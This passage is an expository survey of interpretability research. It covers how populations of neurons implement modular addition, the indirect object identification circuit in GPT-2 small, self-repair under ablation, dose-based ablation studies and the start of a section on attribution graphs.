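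Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency. For most neurons it accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights. Each neuron also has a phase φ, an offset on the circle, and the phase of its output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of its input. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, which is the same size for all neurons of one frequency, a neuron adds

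ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ)

to the logit of each answer c. The first factor, in which ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, is the neuron's activation, and the second is its fixed pattern of output weights over the answers. The inputs change only the height of that pattern, so a single neuron favours the same answers whatever a and b are.

The sum over many neurons behaves differently. If their phases cover the circle evenly, it approximates an integral, and Yip and colleagues give its exact value:

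∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

with φ running once round the circle. The right side is the formula for the correct answer. In effect the MLP does numerical integration, the schoolroom method of finding the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

### Why five neurons work better than four or six

How many neurons the integral needs follows from writing the activation as a sum of waves. Let θ = ω(a + b)/2 + φ. The Fourier series of the activation is

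ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + (2/35π) cos 6θ − (2/63π) cos 8θ + …

Now let δ = ω(a + b − c), so that the neuron's output pattern becomes cos(2θ − δ). Multiplying the pattern by a wave cos mθ gives two new waves:

½ cos((m + 2)θ − δ) + ½ cos((m − 2)θ + δ)

Only m = 2 produces a term without θ. This term, (1/3π) cos δ, is the signal. Every other term varies with θ, and therefore with the neuron's phase. In a single neuron, the largest of these spurious terms is three times the size of the signal, two more are 2.4 times its size, and another equals it.

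Summing over neurons with N evenly spaced phases cancels every term in qθ unless q is a multiple of N. So four neurons leave the term in 4θ, which comes from the same cos 2θ wave as the signal and is exactly as large. This term remains because doubling the phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives only multiples of 180°. Every output pattern is then either cos ωc or −cos ωc, and no combination of these can distinguish c from −c.

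Five neurons do much better. The series has no odd waves beyond cos θ, so there is no spurious term in 5θ. The largest spurious term is in 10θ. It comes from the cos 8θ wave and is 3/63 of the signal, or about 5%. A sixth neuron would raise the largest spurious term to 20%, because evenly spaced phases would then come in opposite pairs with identical output patterns.

Removing one of the five neurons reduces the signal by a fifth but brings back every term that had cancelled. The largest of these terms is 75% as large as the remaining signal. The effect on the answer depends on the input. The table shows the case a = b = 0, where the correct answer is 0 and the five neurons together give 0.5 cos ωc.

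| Phase φ | Activation | Added to the correct answer's logit | Peak of the sum if this neuron is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | On the opposite side of the circle |
| 72° | 0.31 | −0.25 | 14° away |
| 144° | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 216° | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.25 | 14° away in the other direction |

Neighbouring positions on a circle of 59 are 6° apart, so an error of 14° is enough to change the answer that this frequency favours. The neuron at 72° subtracts 0.25 from the correct logit, so removing it raises that logit from 0.5 to 0.75. But the neuron subtracts more from certain wrong answers, and without it one of them has the highest logit. A researcher who looked only at its direct contribution to the correct answer would wrongly conclude that the neuron did harm.

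In the trained network, single neurons matter far less. The average gap between phases at frequency 12 is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. If their phases were evenly spaced and the neurons were equally strong, removing one would reduce the signal by less than 1% and bring back spurious terms of at most 2.6%. The gaps actually vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.049 radians. But the neurons' weights also differ in size, which gives the rectangles different widths and can partly compensate for the uneven gaps.

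### Checking the integral without trying every input

Yip and colleagues wanted a stricter test of their account than a good fit. They treated an explanation as a compression and measured it by how much computation is needed to verify a claim about the network. Verifying a claim while treating the MLP as a black box requires running it on every input. The number of steps is proportional to p² times the number of neurons times the width of the residual stream, or about 228 million multiplications for this model. They aimed for a check in which the number of steps grows only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is roughly 69,000 here.

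The integral makes such a check possible because it allows the approximation error to be bounded without checking each input separately. The curve that the rectangles approximate is never steeper than 2, so its height can change only a little between neighbouring phases. Adding up the largest possible error for each rectangle gives a limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues then added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

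| Error relative to the size of the integral | f = 12 | f = 18 | f = 21 | f = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by trying every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed by the short calculation | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A guarantee of 1 or more would be worthless, because guessing zero would do as well. These guarantees are below 1, but they are at least ten times looser than the measured errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the integration. The errors partly cancel where rectangles overlap in one region and leave a space in the next, but the researchers found no computationally efficient way to account for this. They also did not complete a proof that the network answers correctly, which would need a limit on the error of the whole logit with no terms neglected.

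They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched. Among these 100, the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82% of network-frequency pairs. The integral therefore describes the usual but not the only outcome of training.

The pizza algorithm fails when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then at the centre. Yet the mainline network's logits fitted the clock formula, which has no such weakness, better than the pizza formula (the share of variance explained, R², was 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced this to a much weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually double the main one. The combined effect of these second frequencies adds to the correct answer where the main frequency fails. Anyone who approximated each neuron by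 its main frequency alone would have discarded this contribution as noise.

### The same relation in other ReLU networks

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an even simpler network without attention, also with 512 neurons but with p = 23. The network learned all eleven possible frequencies. At each frequency the phases were spread almost uniformly, and the output phases were again double the input phases.

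Their theory replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the cancellation easier to state. A squared cosine contains only a constant and a cos 2θ wave, so the spurious terms vanish when the doubled phases average to zero around the circle and the quadrupled phases do too. Four evenly spaced neurons fail the condition on quadrupled phases, but three satisfy both. He and colleagues proved that if every frequency has equally many neurons of equal strength that meet these conditions, the logit of c is proportional to

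−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true modulo p and 0 otherwise. For p = 23 and unequal inputs, this gives 10.5 for the correct answer, 4.75 for 2a and 2b, and −1 for everything else. The two false peaks come from the factor that depends on a − b, and no arrangement of phases removes them. They do no harm as long as the correct answer stays well ahead.

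He and colleagues also tested which property of the activation function the network relies on by replacing ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. It fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with the identity function or the cube. The Fourier series explains this difference, because the signal comes only from the cos 2θ wave, and the identity and the cube of a cosine do not contain one. This explanation predicts the combined output of all 512 neurons, and nothing about an individual neuron suggests it.

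The exact shape of the weights matters less than their phases. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on 30% of the pairs for p = 97. The input weights were nearly square waves, which jump between a high value and a low one, rather than cosines. The inputs a and b have separate weights, and the output phase equals the sum of their two phases, which generalizes the doubling rule.

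Swaroop then built networks by hand, with square-wave inputs, cosine outputs and random phases that obeyed this rule. A single neuron's contribution to the correct logit was unreliable, with an average only 0.3 times its standard deviation. The networks became accurate only as the population grew:

| Neurons | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 7.4% | 44% | 80% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

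Swaroop also tested networks that had failed to learn the task. When 30% of the training labels were random, the networks got just 0.40% of unseen pairs right. Swaroop extracted each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced the weights with ideal waves that had the same frequencies and phases. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights and concluded that it did not supply the algorithm by itself. The result shows that the phases in the failed networks already had the right relation, which someone who judged the networks by their behaviour, or by ablating parts of them, would have had little reason to suspect. It does not show that the failed networks were computing sums, because the procedure supplies the clean shape of the waves and gives every neuron equal strength.

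### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes the same population without integrals. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

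This cannot work directly when p is prime, because a prime has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset. A neuron of frequency f has a step size d, the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 after division by p. With p = 59 and f = 12, the step is 5, because 12 × 5 = 60. On this neuron's circle 0, 5, 10 and 15 are neighbours, and the approximate coset around c is the run

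…, c − 10, c − 5, c, c + 5, c + 10, …

for some number of steps in each direction. McCracken and colleagues proved that a first-layer neuron with sinusoidal weights is active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. Neurons of the same frequency select different approximate cosets, and another frequency has another step size. Adding the outputs leaves the correct answer ahead because it belongs to the selected sets at every frequency, whereas a near miss at one frequency is usually far away at the others.

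The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network uses m random frequencies and each contributes a cosine of equal size, their theorem guarantees a lead for the correct answer once m is large enough, and the required number grows with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer leads by more than a tenth of its own score. A modulus a hundred times larger would need only nine. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained used three to five frequencies. Simpler networks like the one that He and colleagues studied use every frequency.

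McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of carrying out this one procedure. Their account is fair if we consider only which answers each neuron is active for, but it omits details that the integral includes, such as why five neurons do better than six. The theorem also assumes sinusoidal neurons, which Swaroop's square waves only roughly resemble. So one network can have several true descriptions at different levels of detail. Other small networks raise the harder problem of conflicting explanations.

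### Neurons against a background

These accounts describe the population of neurons in a trained network. Mean-field theory is an attempt to predict that population by treating each part as responding only to the average of the others. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026) compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery. The economy affects the bakery, but the bakery's closing does not noticeably affect the economy, even though the economy is made up of such businesses.

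For a layer of neurons, the background is their combined output. It determines the probability of each possible setting of one neuron's weights, and a large number of neurons drawn with those probabilities must add up to the same background. A background that meets this condition is self-consistent, and in many cases of interest there is only one. The approximation works best when every part interacts with many others. It is poor for the two-dimensional Ising model, where each spin has four neighbours, but better suited to a wide layer whose neurons all add to the same output.

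*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applied this to modular addition. It used the set-up of *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), a two-layer network with a squared activation that has an exact solution in cosines. The 2023 paper by Rubin and colleagues assumes that training is noisy and continues until the statistics of the weights stop changing. The probability that a neuron has particular weights then falls with the size of those weights and rises with how well the neuron's output matches the whole network's remaining error.

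Symmetry simplifies the problem enormously. Shifting a and b round the circle merely shifts the answer, and as a result the remaining error always has the same shape as the target. A single number, the unlearned fraction α, describes the entire background. The frequencies also separate. If r is the squared size of a neuron's weights at one frequency, the negative logarithm of its probability is proportional to

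r − uα²r² + (γ/3)r³

where u rises as the noise in training falls and γ is small. The first term penalises large weights, and the second rewards weights that reduce the error. The third comes from an extra penalty that Rubin and colleagues added to keep the calculation tractable, though they report similar results with a more natural one.

When u is small, the only probable value of r is near zero, so the neurons have small random weights and learn nothing useful. As u grows, a second probable value appears at a much larger r, where the neuron's weights form a cosine. At first only some neurons move there. Each one that moves reduces α, which weakens the reward for the rest, so for a while the two groups coexist like water droplets in vapour. With p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, they coexist as the noise falls from about 0.227 to about 0.175, while α drops from 1 to about 0.7. Below the lower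 noise level, every neuron specialises.

The formula depends on the size of a neuron's weights but not on their phase, so every phase is equally probable. In a large population, the even spread of phases that the integral requires therefore follows from the symmetry of the task, without coordination between neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the cosines in a related way, directly from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that the network would use frequencies.

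Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically for modular addition and found the result consistent with the weights in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. Their main test on trained networks used 200 networks that learned a cubic function instead. Vaintrob and Greenspan call the work a complete explanation, verified by experiment to very high precision, which is a stronger claim than the main evidence for modular addition supports. The calculation also assumes that the network has in effect seen all pairs, so it explains how the cosines appear but not the delay between memorising and generalising. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies that delay using the renormalisation methods used for magnets, though it first has to construct a notion of distance between neurons.

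Vaintrob and Greenspan tested self-consistency more directly on a toy task with two input numbers. They trained a wide two-layer network and plotted each neuron's two input weights as a point. The points formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then froze the network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently of the others and from its own random start. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them had nearly the same loss as the original. When they used the wrong background, from a network whose weights formed a plainer cloud, the new neurons did not reproduce it.

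The control rules out the possibility that any neuron trained on this task would end up in the clover leaf. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives related evidence for ReLU networks, showing that a neuron trained on modular addition with no background need not settle on a single frequency. The evidence from the toy task is still preliminary, since the match between the clouds is visual and the task is very simple. The background also came from neurons that had trained together, so the experiment shows that such a population can reproduce itself one neuron at a time, but not that isolated neurons would arrive at the same structure.

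Vaintrob and Greenspan write that two-layer networks are a special case because their neurons compute particularly simple functions and there is only one background to solve for. The theory extends to more layers, but it works best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep networks, and is probably less useful where a computation depends strongly on depth. They think that if real networks divide into neurons and backgrounds, the backgrounds will be very complex and finding them will take sophisticated tools.

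### Does the whole follow from the parts?

Modular addition illustrates Wimsatt's point that additivity depends on the scale of measurement. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, so in a network with one hidden layer their contributions to the logits add up exactly. In the five-neuron example, the logit of the correct answer is 0.5 with all the neurons, 0.75 without the one at 72°, 0.75 without the one at 288° and 1 without both. The interaction term is 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 1 = 0. If the score is instead 1 when this frequency favours the correct answer and 0 when it does not, the same four cases score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction term is 2, because removing either neuron alone causes an error but removing both does not.

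This case counts in favour of recovering the algorithm from its parts, but against studying the parts one at a time. A list of every neuron's frequency, phase and strength contains the whole algorithm, and Yip and colleagues obtained the integral from such a list. But the accuracy of the sum depends on how the phases are distributed across the whole set of neurons. Ablating single neurons in a wide network would not reveal this dependence either, because each neuron makes so little difference. Describing the neurons together adds a variable to sort them by, a reason why their errors cancel, and a way to bound those errors without trying every input.

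Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case. The task is perfectly symmetrical, the network has one hidden layer, and mathematicians already understood waves on a circle. Yip and colleagues still describe their method as highly labour-intensive and say that it needs automated tools before it can be used in practice. In a language model, researchers would first have to discover which property of the neurons plays the role of phase.

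## Indirect object identification, where measured contributions do not add up

The components of a language model respond to one another's output, unlike the neurons in a modular addition network with one hidden layer. Researchers have studied the consequences most closely in the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

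In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, identifies indirect objects. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. The score averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

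### How the circuit finds the name

In their explanation, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute this procedure to a circuit of 26 heads, which they found by working backwards from the logits with path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but on one route from a head to later components, they replaced the head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. If the score fell, the route had carried information needed for the task.

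A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight. It sets the weights by comparing the query, a vector computed at its own position, with a vector at each position it can draw on. The table follows the example sentence from the first "John" to the output.

| Class of heads | Position where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | That the preceding word was "John" |
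| Induction heads | The second "John" | Where the first "John" is, which they find through the previous token heads |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Where the first "John" is, which they attend to directly |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The last word | A change in the name movers' queries that steers their attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | The last word | A copy of the name they attend to, usually "Mary" |
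| Negative name mover heads | The last word | The same name with the sign reversed, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | The last word | A copy of a name, mainly when the name movers are missing |

Much of the information passed through the circuit is a pointer to a position in the sentence. Altering the position information in the output of the induction and duplicate token heads lowered the score at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name without changing its position had less than 8% of that effect.

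Ablating all three of the circuit's name movers at once lowered the score by only 5%, even though they carry out its last step. Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found other heads writing the correct name to the output. They labelled the eight strongest as backups. In the undamaged model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two followed the subject. The researchers suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that sets some activations to zero at random and so trains a network to tolerate missing parts.

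### Testing whether the circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and found that the remaining heads achieved 87% of the full model's score. They called this measure faithfulness, and pointed out that it is a weak test when parts are redundant. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough to do the task, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness despite missing half of the mechanism.

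They therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be the average score, M the whole model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in C. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. In the example of two identical circuits, taking K to be the whole circuit that the researcher found leaves C with nothing, while M continues to work.

Testing every K is impractical because a set of n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so 26 heads have about 67 million. At ten subsets a second, testing them all would take 78 days, and with ten more heads it would take more than two centuries. Wang and colleagues instead tested ten random subsets, each class of heads as a whole, and ten subsets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The circuit passed on the random subsets and the classes, but on the greedy subsets the discrepancy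 reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score. The greedy subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score, differing by 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so it was a worse account of what the model contains despite its better faithfulness score.

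All of these experiments left the MLPs in place. In early trials, the researchers had ablated the MLPs one at a time, and the model could still do the task unless the first was ablated. When they ablated the other eleven together, it could no longer do the task. The model therefore needs at least some of those eleven, although each had looked dispensable when ablated alone.

A better search algorithm may not solve the general problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies it for networks made only of MLP layers. One version is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one input. This problem and many variants are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many remain hard for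 shallow networks, or when an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be easier. The paper also identifies a more modest problem that an efficient algorithm can solve, which is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. That circuit may also contain neurons that do nothing.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

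Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define what happened to the name movers in terms of two measurements. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The total effect of ablating it is the change in that logit after all later components have recomputed their outputs. Self-repair is the difference between them:

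self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1. Its direct effect changes by −3 and the logit by −1, so self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. Later components make up 2 of the 3 lost units.

That figure doesn't show how the later heads did this. A later head might have been inactive and started to add 2 to the logit, or it might have been subtracting 2 in response to the ablated head's output and stopped when that output disappeared. In the table, A is the ablated head, B is the later head, and each number is the logit that the two produce together.

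| Role of B | Both present | Without A | Without B | Without both | Self-repair when A is removed | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Standing opponent | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The interaction term, which is the difference between the effect of ablating A and B together and the sum of their separate effects, is the same in both cases. A joint ablation therefore shows that A and B are related but does not by itself show how. Ablating only B distinguishes the two cases, because it changes nothing if B is an inactive backup but raises the logit by 2 if B was already lowering it. In a real model, the results are rarely this easy to interpret, because B is one of many components and some of the others respond to changes in B.

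### The Hydra effect and later studies

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a much larger language model, with 7 billion parameters, and on a different task, completing prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time by resampling, which means replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt, and averaged over 15 such replacements.

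An ablation removes a layer's direct effect and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones. For most prompts and layers, the total effects were smaller. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation was only partial. The researchers named it after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The later MLPs, which had been lowering the correct logit, also lowered it less after the ablation, so both kinds of change in the table above seemed to occur together. The developers had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

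Rushing and Nanda then moved from selected prompts to ordinary text. They resampled single heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, typically over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied enormously between tokens. It ranged from near zero to more than the head's original direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. They considered a single clean explanation unlikely, but found two mechanisms that each account for part of the self-repair.

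One is the final normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream usually lowers ρ, the scale by which the model divides, and so enlarges every other contribution. If ρ′ is the new scale, and no other component changes, then

change in the logit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) × old logit + (ρ/ρ′) × change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, a ratio of only 1.02 means that removing the head changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. That is less than half of the 0.5 the head added, even though no later head or neuron changed its output. Normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the tokens where that head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

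The other mechanism, called anti-erasure, again involves components that oppose others. Here they are neurons in the last MLP that partly cancel what an earlier head has written, and cancel less when the head is ablated. A few of them account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest neuron restored at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

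Rushing and Nanda also considered the broader hypothesis that many layers each make a similar small improvement to a provisional answer in the residual stream. If one head fails to move a name, the information that a name is needed stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can act on it. Consistent with this, the backup heads began to move names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. The backup heads also move names in some ordinary text. But the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous token heads, so the hypothesis probably does not cover every kind of head.

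### Turning one component down gradually

An ablation compares a network with and without a component, so it can give the same two readings for a component that switches on and one that responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished the two kinds by changing a component's signal in steps.

They asked four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions) whether short factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verdicts. Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner. With m for the midpoint of the two and Δ =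 a′ − a, the researchers set the activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it has the same value on both statements, and at −1 it has its normal value on the partner statement. If the activation is normally 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, doses of 1, ½, 0 and −1 set it to 6, 5, 4 and 2 on the true statement.

With the core held at a given dose, the researchers also replaced the activation of a later unit, usually a single neuron, with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the same dose. The resulting fall in the verdict gap is the unit's contribution at that dose, E(λ). They measured the gap with the core altered both before and after the replacement, so the core's own effect on the verdict cancels out.

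A backup that switches on should stay flat as λ falls and then rise once the signal is weak enough. A unit that always responds in proportion should give a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and the slope γ is its response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it pushes harder against the verdict when the core pushes harder for it. A unit with a positive slope is a relay.

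The researchers examined 81 later units whose output weights raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsehood. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each unit's line at doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error at these new doses was 9% of the range of the unit's contribution.

One neuron in Qwen shows how this affects claims of self-repair. It opposes the verdict at every dose from normal to fully reversed, but less strongly as the core is reversed. Its fitted contribution is about −2.9 at the normal dose, −1.8 at the neutral dose and −0.6 when the core is fully reversed. Someone who neutralised the core would record a gain of 1.1 from this neuron and might mistake it for a backup.

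The straight-line fit is weaker evidence than this. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the squared error, so the data support a smooth response but not necessarily a linear one. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the straight lines no longer fit. Each data point is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs, and the average could still change smoothly if a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair. The strongest counterweights already work against the verdict in the unmodified model, which is a better argument against dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some other component might normally be inactive and switch on after an ablation.

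### The backup heads again

The same researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with sentences about Mary and John. They varied two of the three name movers and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Five heads labelled as backups had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, which add up to about a third of that head's slope. Most of the measured compensation therefore came from a head that normally suppresses the answer, and the backups that responded did so gradually.

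This weakens the original picture, in which backup heads are a reserve that takes over after damage, but doesn't rule it out. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response. Wang and colleagues had found them by removing all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues altered only two, so these heads might still switch on when all three are removed. The statistical results are also fragile because there are so few heads. If the normal dose is left out of the fit, two of the later heads are no longer statistically significant, while one earlier head, which the name movers cannot influence, becomes significant.

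The second negative name mover was an exception, because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it received the name movers' signal largely through the other negative name mover. The relation became clear only after they controlled that head as well, which turned the curve into a line and nearly quadrupled the slope.

Before these results, self-repair was a good candidate for structure that belongs to the whole network, because the model seemed able to protect its output from damage and no component showed this ability until another was missing. But if the compensation is mostly standing opposition, researchers can find much of it in the undamaged model, as relations between particular components, and can even predict some of it from the weights. In each of the four larger models, units whose input weights aligned more closely with the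 core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, although alignment does not distinguish counterweights from relays.

Joint ablation remains the way to look for backups that are truly dormant. In concurrent work that Ahmad and colleagues describe, Gong and colleagues (2026) automate what Wang's team did by hand, removing the main components and then searching for others whose ablation now has a larger effect. This method depends on a correct first guess at the main components. It also tests an ablated model, where a head may do a job that it does not do in the intact model.

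### Changing the ablation or the prompt

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the ablated heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues replaced each output with the head's average over sentences with three different names. They rejected zeros because later components may rely on a head's usual output as a constant background, and because zeros gave noisy results. If they had averaged over the task's own sentences, which all repeat a name, an "ablated" head would still have signalled the repetition. The 87% therefore measures the circuit's faithfulness under one kind of ablation. Ahmad and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which the choice of ablation changed either which components looked important or how faithful a circuit appeared.

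Their dose scale helps to explain why. Setting an activation to v amounts to giving the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For the neuron with activations of 6 and 2, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. On the false statement, where Δ has the opposite sign, it is a dose of +2, so the ablation doubles the signal it was supposed to remove. Setting the activation to the average, 4, is neutral for this pair but not for pairs with a different midpoint. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for GPT-2 small, mean ablation was neutral for the typical pair, but its dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of pairs in one name mover and 40% in the other.

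Resampling is even less predictable. A replacement from a statement with the same verdict gives a dose near 1 and changes almost nothing, while one from a statement with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1. Part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens may therefore come from the ablation rather than the model, though Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda also showed that zero ablation can mislead. In a small Pythia model, zeroing a head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. There was no later component to compensate, so only the normalisation could be responsible.

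Another way to test a circuit is to change the wording of the prompts, because an explanation built on 15 templates may describe only those templates. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as Wang and colleagues proposed, then repeating both names should confuse it. To test this, they added a sentence between the trip to the store and the gift, such as a remark that Mary had a good day.

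| Sentences | Average score | Model prefers the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeating the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeating the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was right, and the middle row shows that the extra sentence alone did not reduce performance. The three-step procedure would discard both names here and have nothing left to output, but GPT-2 small still ranked the correct name higher about 77% of the time. The published circuit does not explain how the model distinguishes the two names when both occur twice. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which could not happen in the sentences they had used to derive the circuit.

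## Attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time

Wang and colleagues wanted one circuit to explain a whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes how a model produced one token in response to one prompt. Its parts are features instead of attention heads. The method comes from Anthropic, where Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to an 18-layer research model and to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

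### Replacing neurons with features

MLPs are hard to trace through because a feature in an MLP's output usually depends on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input.

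Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Its activation is

a = e·x if e·x exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where e is a vector that the transcoder learns for that feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP outputs and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on any token.

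A replacement model uses these features in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

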